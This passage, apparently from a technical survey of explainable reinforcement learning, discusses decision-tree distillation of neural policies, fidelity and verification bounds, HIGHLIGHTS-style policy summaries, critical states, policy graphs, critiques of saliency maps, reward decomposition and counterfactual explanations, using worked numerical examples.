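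Two policies can also score equally well but behave differently. In a student seminar paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) used a tree at most seven tests deep to replace a network that balances a pole. Like the network, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials. But the network varied its force smoothly, while the tree kept switching direction at high frequency, which would wear out a real motor. The paper's figures for the pole's swing contradict its own failure limit, so they are best ignored. The jerkiness comes from giving each leaf a fixed force, so not all readable policies have it. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that stay close to a network's behaviour in a car-racing simulator, and some of these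 drove more smoothly than the network.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) observes that in mission-critical settings people often prefer to deploy a simpler policy even though it performs worse. Its method extracts simple policies, such as linear ones, from a trained agent's stored experience.

### What 99 percent agreement leaves open

Suppose the network controls the agent and the tree predicts the network's action correctly in 99% of steps. If errors are independent, the chance that the tree is correct for 200 steps in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of runs, the tree is wrong at least once. To reduce that to 5% of runs, the tree would have to be correct in about 99.97% of steps.

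Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because a tree that is wrong in one state is often wrong in similar states. If agreement is still 99% but the disagreements come in blocks of ten, only about 18% of runs contain any. The operator may be no better off, because the account in those runs is wrong for ten steps in a row, perhaps in the one kind of situation where it matters.

The most detailed recent example is Farooq and Iqbal's *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). They trained networks to steer five simulated drones searching a grid for three targets in up to 200 steps, then fitted a tree to each drone's network. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of decisions. PRISM calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, well under the 1% limit.

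To carry such a result over to the network, Farooq and Iqbal prove a worst-case bound:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. The bound covers the worst case, in which every disagreement leads straight to a collision. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2, the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full run. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound places no limit on the collision risk, as they acknowledge. It would guarantee a risk below 1% only if a tree disagreed with its network at most about once in 29,000 steps.

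They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with PRISM's figures for the trees:

| Property | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone breaches the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

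The safety figures are close, and the networks do slightly better in every row. Farooq and Iqbal also found that only 7% of disagreements between the trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas with three or more neighbours in communication range. This breakdown explains why the collision figures match better than those for capturing all the targets, and it is more informative than the 97.9% alone.

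But the simulation shows that the networks are safe, and it gives an estimate for them that does not depend on the trees. Without the simulation, nobody would know that the trees' 0.3% was a good estimate. The trees still help explain why collisions are rare, and the proof would apply to the drones if the trees controlled them.

High agreement can also be too easy to achieve. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees and linear models to agents that play Atari games. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a tree with a single leaf would match it perfectly on them. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict numbers rather than choose actions. Its surrogates often matched a network closely but missed what made it more accurate than simpler models, and several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.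 For an agent, the equivalent would be a tree that copies all the routine decisions but misses the few that earn the reward, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor.

An exact surrogate would avoid these problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite sample from those that provably match it on every input. As an example of the second kind, it gives an algorithm that merges a collection of decision trees into one equivalent tree. Trees extracted from neural policies, including all those above, match the policy only on samples.

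### Size, readability and expert features

Kohler and colleagues distinguish between how hard it is to work out a policy's action for a given state and how hard it is to read the entire policy. Farooq and Iqbal's trees are at most 15 tests deep, so a person can trace any single decision in a minute or two, but each tree has about 1,800 tests, too many to keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes VIPER for producing deep trees that give a rule for every decision but are too large for a person to work through.

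Small policies aren't always clear either. Kohler and colleagues print a program for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v, the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do not push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

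The program's next action is easy to calculate, but its strategy is not obvious from the numbers. Solving the inequalities shows that near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the program mostly pushes the way the car is already going. It pushes left if the car is rolling left at more than about 0.009 per step, and otherwise nearly always pushes right.

Kohler and colleagues compared linear policies, trees and small networks, using running time and file size as stand-ins for the two senses of readability. No type was best on every task. For example, a small network gave the best trade-off between readability and score in a moon-landing task, while a tree gave the best one in Pong. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. None of their small policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables, though a better search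 might find one that does.

Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and prune it. Their best method removes the tests that the policy uses least, reruns the policy, and restores a test if the score falls too far. In cart-pole, this reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. In a moon-landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves reached 90% of the network's score and one with 32 leaves reached 78%. The method records every cut, so an engineer can check what each one changed.

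Pruning by use is risky if the tree is meant to explain how an agent handles emergencies, because the tests for emergencies are among the least used. Checking the score protects these tests only if emergencies occur often enough in the evaluation runs to affect the average. Ringer and Tokic also concede that a larger tree with clear tests may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure tests, and they did not evaluate their trees with human readers.

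This suggests a different remedy, giving the tree better quantities to test. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so if the right action depends on a combination of angle and speed, the tree needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary. Al-Tamari and Kadour added "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity, a quantity familiar to control engineers. One test on it can replace many tests on angle and velocity separately. For the drones, Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 such features, including the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range. With trees of the same depth, agreement rose from 78.2% on the raw observations to 97.9% with these features. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, and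 likewise lets users supply their own tests.

Expert features answer much of the objection about size, at least where experts know what matters. Reading 1,800 tests is still hard, but Farooq and Iqbal suggest that an auditor could look only at the paths that lead to likely collisions, which contain 8 to 15 nodes. Without such features, a tree's tests can be meaningless to people even when its structure is easy to follow. The trees in *ReShap*, for example, test 16 quantities that a network computes from the screen image, and names like "Feature 2" don't tell a player what those quantities represent.

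Named features can mislead readers about what the network computes. Even if a tree that tests "distance to nearest target" predicts a drone's actions well, the network may rely on something else that usually varies with distance but stops doing so when conditions change. The tree is evidence of what the drone does in the sampled situations, but not of why it does it.

### Policies that are readable from the start

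If engineers build the policy in readable form from the start, they have no neural network to approximate. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) does this for small battles in the video game StarCraft 2, using fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule uses labels that apply by degrees, so a unit's health can be partly "low" and partly "moderate". To decide whom a soldier shoots, the agent labels each target's health on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and the number of other soldiers already attacking it on a four-step scale from "none" to "all". The rules turn these labels into a bid between 0% and 100% for each target, and the soldier fires at the target with the highest bid.

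The designers used their knowledge of the game to choose the inputs and overall structure. A genetic algorithm then adjusted the labels and rules by trying many variants, keeping the ones that fought best and recombining them. After training, the designers used Z3 and a model checker to check whether the agent met four specifications of safe behaviour. When they found counterexamples, they corrected the agent and checked it again, until it met all four. Each correction changed the policy that plays the game, which the toy Pong repair did not do.

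Several fuzzy rules can apply at once, and the agent blends their results, so reading one rule is not enough to predict a bid. The paper suggests showing the operator the label that applies most strongly to each input. This is simple, but leaving out the other rules could mislead an operator when two labels apply almost equally.

More recently, researchers have had language models write the policy as a program. Earlier program-writing methods needed a specially designed programming language, which limited what the policies could do, according to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025). Language models can write in an ordinary programming language, but they are poor at guessing numerical constants, so the paper's method uses a separate optimiser to tune these. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model receives records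 of past runs and writes a Python function that maps the current observation to an action.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, go further and give a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the environment's source code. Codex works out from the code how actions lead to rewards, writes a policy, tries it and revises it. The finished program runs without the language model. Zhang and colleagues report that these programs match or beat conventional reinforcement learning across several game and control benchmarks, with far less trial and error.

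This works where the environment is a program, such as a game or simulator. A blood bank has no source code, so an engineer would have to write a simulator first, and the policy could exploit any mistake in it. The operator's problem also remains, because a language model wrote the code and no person decided what the program should do. But the operator reads the same program that chooses the actions, and an engineer who finds a bad rule in it can change that line.

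## Summaries that show an agent's behaviour in selected situations

Engineers can also summarise a large policy without approximating it, by showing a person what the agent does in a few chosen situations. Such a policy summary usually consists of several trajectories, each a sequence of consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. The trajectories come from real or simulated runs, so they show the agent's actual actions, whereas a surrogate's actions can differ from the agent's. Viewers can still get the wrong idea of the policy, because they have to infer the agent's behaviour everywhere else from these few situations, so the choice of situations matters a lot.

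### State importance

The usual criterion is state importance, the gap between the values of the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Saulières traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996. The quantity equals the weight VIPER gives a state when it trains a tree, provided the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In one hypothetical state, the agent's three actions have values of 10, 9.5 and 9, so the state's importance is 1. In another, its two actions have values of 3 and −20, so the importance is 23. Every action in the first state has a higher value than either action in the second, but a viewer learns more about the agent's competence from the second, because a mistake there does so much harm.

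A dangerous state can have low importance. State 1 of the four-state model is the operator's warning of failure under the a0 policy, but its importance is 0 because only one action is available there.

The formula also gives a lot of weight to the worst action, however absurd. A car on a motorway can always steer into the barrier, so almost every moment of the drive would count as important. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, concede that the measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, since an agent will never consider the worst one. Other researchers compare the best action with the average or with the second best:

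| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, −20 | 23 | 11.5 | 23 |
| 10, 9.9, −50 | 60 | 20 | 0.1 |

The last row could describe a car that can pass an obstacle on either side or hit it. Whether this state belongs in a summary depends on what the viewer wants to know. The state is a good test of whether the car avoids obstacles, but the side it picks hardly matters.

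### A short film of important moments

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and saves video clips of its most important moments. In their experiments with the game Ms. Pac-Man, it went through 50 games and kept five clips. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state. If it has fewer than five clips, or if the state is more important than the least important one in the collection, it saves a 40-step clip that ends ten steps after that state. Once the collection is full, each new clip replaces the least important one.

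To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm then ignores the next 50 states, so it can miss a crucial moment that comes 20 steps after a fairly important one. A similar moment will often occur in another game, though it may not if that kind of moment is rare.

The important moments in Ms. Pac-Man include close encounters with ghosts and chances to eat a power pellet, which makes the ghosts edible for a while. Amir and Amir hid the score so that viewers would judge the play itself. Participants picked the better of two agents more often from clips of important moments than from random clips. Later researchers still compare their methods with HIGHLIGHTS; *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, does so for summaries written as text.

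If the most important states resemble each other, the five clips may all show nearly the same escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose the summary holds two ghost chases with importances of 23 and 21 and a power-pellet clip with an importance of 6, and a new chase has an importance of 22. The basic algorithm would drop the power-pellet clip. The variant would keep it, because it would compare the new chase only with the old chase it most resembles. The designer has to supply a measure of similarity, such as the distance between lists of features.

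Both versions produce an unrepresentative sample by design. If a ghost catches the agent in one of five clips, the viewer can't tell from this how often that happens. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is, so people don't give single events too much or too little weight.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people critical states to help them decide whether to use a robot and when to take control from it. These are states in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. Under one of the paper's two definitions, a state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of the actions by more than a set threshold.

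The other definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With three actions, an even split has an entropy of 1.58 bits, while a split of 98%, 1% and 1% has 0.16 bits. Low entropy means the robot strongly prefers a few actions, so Huang and colleagues count such states as critical. This definition works only if the robot acts randomly when its choice makes little difference. They therefore used a training method that rewards it for doing so. Other training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, for which every state looks critical.

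*CARL* (2025), which presents a training method, reports the opposite pattern in its agents. Entropy was higher in the states that mattered most, because several actions seemed plausible there. Selecting low-entropy states therefore finds important states where the agent has settled on an action, but an operator may be more interested in important states where it is still undecided.

Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of a simulated car driving on a highway and kept the most critical 10%. They grouped these states into ten clusters by similarity in the network's internal representation, then showed the most critical state from each cluster. They found the value-based definition of a critical state more reliable in practice.

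A viewer compares the states the robot considers critical with those the viewer considers critical. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that considers it critical to stop for red lights, for pedestrians on a crosswalk and for empty crosswalks. Considering it critical to stop for an empty crosswalk is clearly a mistake, and a passenger might decline to ride. Another passenger might accept the car but notice that the examples include no pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and be ready to take control in that situation.

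The comparison can reveal faults that are not apparent from overall performance. Two of Huang and colleagues' driving policies crashed at similar rates, averaging one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. But the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle, and at least two of its ten critical states were not critical. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy with senseless critical states will fail outside its training conditions even if it does well within them, but they leave the question open.

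Users will find it much harder to notice a missing situation than a wrong one. The car may well treat pedestrians outside crosswalks as critical, but the ten states shown may include another state from the same cluster instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know the task and guess correctly what else the robot considers critical.

### Examples chosen for a particular viewer

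Selecting situations by importance or criticality doesn't account for what the viewer already knows. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes another approach, choosing examples from which a simulated viewer could reconstruct the policy. The simulated viewer may learn by imitation, extending the actions it sees to similar states, or infer which rewards the agent is pursuing. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) starts from the user's existing beliefs and selects demonstrations that should lead them to infer the correct reward.

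*Trust me on this* (2025) selects examples of an agent's behaviour to help someone decide when to take over from it. One of its scores comes from training a small classifier on the states and actions in a candidate summary, then testing how well the classifier predicts the agent's actions in other states. This roughly measures a summary's fidelity before any person sees it. But predicting the agent's actions everywhere is not quite the right goal, because knowing what the agent does in some common situations doesn't help anyone decide when to take over. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car on an open road.

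### Answers in words

A set of clips may not answer an operator's specific question. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions such as "When do you do X?" It finds the states in which the robot chooses X and describes each with true-or-false statements that the operator understands. It then looks for a short logical description that covers these states and leaves out the others.

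Imagine a warehouse robot and three statements: the battery is low, the robot is carrying a box, and the charger is near. These allow eight combinations, and the robot docks in three of them:

- Battery low, no box, charger near
- Battery low, no box, charger far
- Battery low, carrying a box, charger near

The answer to "When do you dock?" reduces to "When the battery is low and either the charger is near or I have no box." Conversely, the system could collect the low-battery states and report what the robot does in them. Hayes and Shah applied their method to hand-written controllers and to reinforcement learning with tables and with neural networks.

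The vocabulary limits how good the answers can be. If the robot's decision to dock also depends on its motor temperature, but no statement mentions temperature, the same description will cover states where it docks and states where it doesn't. The operator gets a fluent sentence even when the vocabulary leaves out something the decision depends on. The operator also has to think of the right question.

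*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that writes summaries without needing a question. It translates states into similar statements and groups them into clusters. In each cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of statements until they make up a set share of the cluster. The summary includes only the statements common to all these combinations.

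Suppose a cluster contains 100 dockings by the warehouse robot, and the algorithm is set to cover at least 90% of them. In 60 dockings the robot has no box and the charger is near, in 32 it has no box and the charger is far, and in 8 it is carrying a box and the charger is near. The two no-box combinations cover 92%, so the algorithm discards the third and reports "battery low, no box". An operator would wrongly conclude that the robot never docks with a box. A summary based on frequency omits unusual cases like these, while one based on importance may show almost nothing but unusual cases.

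Some questions are about a pattern over many runs rather than a particular action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, so that a user can ask why the number is high. In the four-state model, for example, the number could be the share of runs that pass through state 1. The paper analyses how three existing explanation methods could answer such questions but does not implement any of them.

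### Graphs of grouped states

A graph can show how the agent's situations follow one another, which is hard to see from separate clips or sentences. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs for this purpose. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, labelled with the action it takes there. Arrows give the probability of moving from one group to another. Their algorithm builds the graph from recorded transitions and the agent's value estimates:

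1. Sort the transitions by action, leaving out any in which the current policy would act differently.
2. Find the group and the yes-or-no feature for which the feature makes the most difference to the estimated value, and split that group by it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no feature makes more than a set amount of difference.
4. For each pair of groups, count the share of transitions that lead from one to the other.

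The method was tested on an invented manufacturing task in which the agent makes items out of other items. In one example, a group consists of all states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and in those states it makes item 1. Item 1 requires exactly those parts, so a supervisor can confirm that the agent has learned the recipe. The graphs stay small even for very large tasks. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items, which rose from 5 to 30.

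A reader can follow common routes through the graph, look for loops and predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. These predictions were consistently correct in tasks without chance, but in tasks with chance they became less accurate the further ahead they went, because the graph's probabilities for the next group depend only on the current group. If half the states in a group always lead to group X and half to group Y, the graph gives each a probability of 50%, even though the exact state determines which one follows.

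The splitting rule can also hide rare dangers. It scores a feature by the difference in average estimated value between states with and without it, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of states that have the feature. Topin and Veloso set the threshold for splitting a group to 1 in their experiments. A feature that lowers the value by 10 scores 5 if half the states have it, so the algorithm splits the group. If only 1% of states have it, the score is 0.995 and the states stay together. Topin and Veloso interpret the score as the expected change in value when the feature switches, but this interpretation leaves out the square-root factor.

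Their method handles only deterministic policies and yes-or-no features. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that a separate graph for each agent in a team leaves users to work out how the agents cooperate.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues build a related kind of graph from partial observations of an agent. They add a numerical value for each of the agent's intentions, such as delivering soup, which lets them answer "what", "how" and "why" questions about it. The "why" answers still come from patterns in behaviour, so they can't distinguish two agents that behave alike for different reasons.

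### Dangers the agent has not learned

State importance is calculated from the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong. In the invented state with actions worth 3 and −20, suppose the agent never learned that the second action is disastrous and values it at 2.8. The state's importance is then 0.2 instead of 23, which is below the harmless state's importance of 1. HIGHLIGHTS would leave the state out, although the second action is just as dangerous and the agent is more likely to take it.

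The estimate for the worst action may also be the least reliable, since a trained agent seldom takes it. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may overlook states that people would consider important, and suspect that this made the summaries of their less trained agents less useful. This is a serious weakness, because exposing bad agents is one of the main reasons to make a summary.

Value-based critical states have the same problem, and so do abstract policy graphs, which group a dangerous state with safe ones if the agent assigns them similar values. Researchers still use the agent's own outputs to judge how important a state is. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, uses the scores the policy network gives each action.

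Huang and colleagues treat the weakness as informative, since a critical state missing from the summary suggests that the agent doesn't recognise the danger. But the viewer must already know about the danger and notice that the summary omits it. A situation may also be absent because it never came up in the recorded runs, in which case better value estimates would not help.

### Selection by disagreement, novelty and measured risk

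Amir and Amir proposed combining the importance estimates of several agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) instead compares two agents to show how their policies differ. One agent, the leader, acts in the simulation, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other would do. When they disagree, the algorithm lets the other agent follow its own policy for 5 or 10 steps, records where it ends up, and returns it to the leader's path. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

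To rank the disagreements, the algorithm puts both agents' values on a scale from 0 to 1. For each path, it adds the two agents' values for the end state, and the disagreement's score is the difference between the two totals. If the agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, the score is zero. The score is higher if the leader heads into a danger that only the other agent has learned about. For example, the leader might value its own end state at 0.9 and the other agent might value it at 0.1, while both value the other agent's safe end state at 0.8. The totals are then 1.0 and 1.6, so the disagreement scores 0.6 and may well appear in the summary.

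The score can also miss a sharp conflict between the agents. If each agent rates its own end state 0.9 and the other's 0.2, both totals are 1.1, so the score is zero. If both agents trained in the same simulator, they may also share a blind spot.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would improve performance most, so the definition takes the agent's own mistakes into account. In a key-fetching task, the states the method rated most critical matched those found with a known good policy. The work is about training, but a summary could use the same criterion wherever a better policy is available for comparison.

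Researchers have to look beyond an agent's ordinary runs to find situations it rarely or never meets. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds criteria besides importance, such as how often the agent has encountered a situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) moves the agent to states it would not have reached by itself and records what it does from there. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) train a model to generate images of new situations and search these for states of interest, such as risky ones. This search can miss the same dangers as HIGHLIGHTS if it relies on the agent's own estimate of the risk.

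Engineers can measure the effect of mistakes directly instead of relying on the agent's estimates. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates the agent from a given state, replaces several consecutive actions with random ones, and records how much reward the agent loses. Repeating this gives the state's "true criticality". Because the measurement requires simulating the future, the method uses a quicker indicator while the agent is running and relates it statistically to the measured losses. It then calculates a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before its chance of losing more than a set amount of reward reaches 5%.

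*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in the Atari game Beamrider, the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A supervisor who checked only those decisions, and knew the right action each time, could prevent almost half of the losses. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also intervenes in the agent's behaviour, to find which patterns contribute most to success or failure.

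These measurements can reveal a danger the agent never learned, but only if the simulator includes it and the reward penalises it. Random actions may also fail to trigger an accident that requires a particular sequence of mistakes. If engineers have a probabilistic model of the environment, a model checker can calculate each state's risk without random trials.

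## Explanations of a single decision

An operator at work seldom has time for an account of the whole policy. More often the agent has just done something unexpected, and the operator has to decide whether to let it carry on. Saulières counts 54 works that explain a single action by the features of the situation that led to it, and another 31 that explain it by its expected consequences. Between them they answer four questions:

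- What did the agent attend to?
- What was it trading off?
- What would have changed its decision?
- What happens next?

There is little guidance on which method to choose. Only 55 of the 238 explainability papers in the survey compare their method with someone else's.

### What the agent attended to

When an agent's input is an image, the usual tool is a saliency map, a heat map over the image that shows which regions most influenced the action. One method alters part of the image, runs the network again and measures how much its outputs change. Some versions blur a small patch at a time, while others cover a whole object with the background colour. Jacobian saliency instead uses the network's gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. If a network has an attention module, the module's weights can also serve as the map.

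Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers infer from saliency maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents based on these maps. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also inferred what the agent had learned. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

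Saliency maps are made by changing pixels, which can create images that the game never produces, such as a half-blurred ball. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They then made new saliency maps from the altered games. If a bright region means that the agent has learned a concept, the brightness should move with the objects that the concept describes.

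Atrey and colleagues first tried this on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents are well known for opening a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the whole wall, including the tunnel, to the left, and more salient when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

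The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. One possible reason is that the game runs the same way each time, so the agent could use the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, so it did depend on the score, consistent with the map. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course in every case, so the map didn't show how the agent used the score. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

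In Amidar, they also had the impression that enemies became brighter closer to the player. When they moved salient enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness was close to zero (−0.06 to 0.04). They say there was no correlation in 1,000 frames of ordinary play either, which is slightly too strong because one of the five enemies had a weak but statistically clear correlation of −0.28. That correlation disappeared when they moved the enemy themselves.

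Results from two games and one arbitrarily chosen type of agent are enough to show that a saliency map alone does not support claims like the one about tunnels, but not to establish how often maps mislead. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to find hypotheses, which an experimenter should then state in full. Here, the full hypothesis is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partial tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball towards the tunnel. The experimenter can then test each step.

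For agents whose input is a list of measurements, researchers often use SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs. Suppose an agent controls a pump using two inputs, the water level and the target. It sets 5 volts when both inputs have typical values, 6 when only the level has its actual value, 7 when only the target does, and 10 when both do. Switching the level to its actual value adds 1 volt if it is switched first and 3 if it is switched second, so its share is the average, 2. The target's share is 3, and together they account for the 5 extra volts. These shares depend on which values count as typical, and they cover only the present moment.

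### What it was trading off

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show which considerations produced it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) divides the reward into named components and trains the agent to learn a separate Q-value for each. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total Q-value.

Suppose a racing car swerves, and its reward has two components, one for progress and one for crashing:

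| | Swerve | Go straight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Crash penalty | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | +4 |

The car gives up 3 points of progress to avoid 7 points of expected crash penalty. Another car might have the same totals, 5 for swerving and 1 for going straight, but with a crash penalty of −4 either way and progress worth 9 for swerving and 5 for going straight. That car swerves to make more progress. A passenger who saw only the totals could not tell whether a car swerved to avoid a crash or to get ahead.

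Many components make the differences hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If swerving gains 7, 2 and 1 on three components and loses 3 and 1 on two others, the losses total 4, and the gain of 7 outweighs them on its own. The explanation consists of that gain and the larger loss, 3.

Whether the components are accurate depends on how the agent learns them. An earlier algorithm called HRA updates each one as if the agent will pursue only that component from the next step on. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into the wall until time ran out. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would fetch the treasure next, and the gold component as if it would collect the gold next. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the game without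 the gold, so walking into the wall had the higher total. The agent did compare these values, so they correctly explain its odd behaviour, but they don't accurately predict the reward it will receive.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component assuming the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that each component then converges to its true value under the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table. In the grid world, a neural version also came very close to the true values.

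They applied this to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. Close to the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, in this case for low speed and for being near the pad. One would expect avoiding a crash to matter most at that point. The agent landed safely, so its score would not have shown how much it relied on the shaping rewards. A designer who later changed those rewards could change the agent's behaviour more than intended.

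Reward decomposition normally has to begin before training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic agents, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value. For an agent that is already trained, *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code to return each component separately. It then simulates what follows the action and adds up the rewards by component and by time. The breakdown by time helps when an action makes things worse before it makes them better. But these sums come from the simulator and may be quite different from the agent's own estimates when it chose the action.

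### What would have changed the decision

Elashkin and Grumberg's *STACHE* looks for the changes to a situation that would make the agent act differently. It requires a deterministic policy and a state made up of separate variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each non-numerical variable that differs.

Their main example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each of the 500 states consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of four landmarks or inside the taxi) and one of four destinations. Moving the taxi one square counts as a change of 1, as does moving the passenger to any other landmark.

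The search starts from the state in question and works outwards:

1. Ask the policy what it would do in the current state.
2. If the action is the same as the original one, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further from there.
4. Take the next state from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

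The region is a connected set of states in which the agent takes the same action. The search visits nearer states first and always finds the smallest change that flips the action, because every closer state has the original action, so the search can pass through it. If the region is too large to map, a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the nearest states where the action changes.

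In one state, the taxi is at the same landmark as the passenger, and the trained agent chooses to pick the passenger up. The region for this decision contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Of the nine ways to change the original state by one unit, two therefore keep the action the same, and the other seven change it, including moving the taxi one row down. This is the right behavior, since picking up a passenger makes sense only where there is one.

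Elashkin and Grumberg compared the agent at three stages of training:

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger is here | North, into a wall (9 states) | Pick up (3) | Pick up (3) |
| Passenger is to the south | – | North, the wrong way (1) | South (125) |

As the agent improved, the region shrank for the pickup and grew for the drive south. Readers can therefore infer little about quality from a region's size unless they know how precise the action ought to be. The same problem arises in the paper's second environment, an empty room with a goal, where Elashkin and Grumberg call a decision to move forward brittle because its region has only two states. But an agent facing another way often ought to turn, so a small region might equally reflect precision, as it does for the pickup. Elashkin and Grumberg also found that in some cases the agent would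 turn into a wall if its orientation changed, which is stronger evidence of brittleness.

The smallest change that alters the decision also depends on how the engineer describes the state. Measuring the grid in half-squares would double the distance between taxi positions but leave a change of passenger location at 1, so the nearest states with a different decision could change even if the policy stayed the same. The region can also include states that never occur. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states are unreachable.

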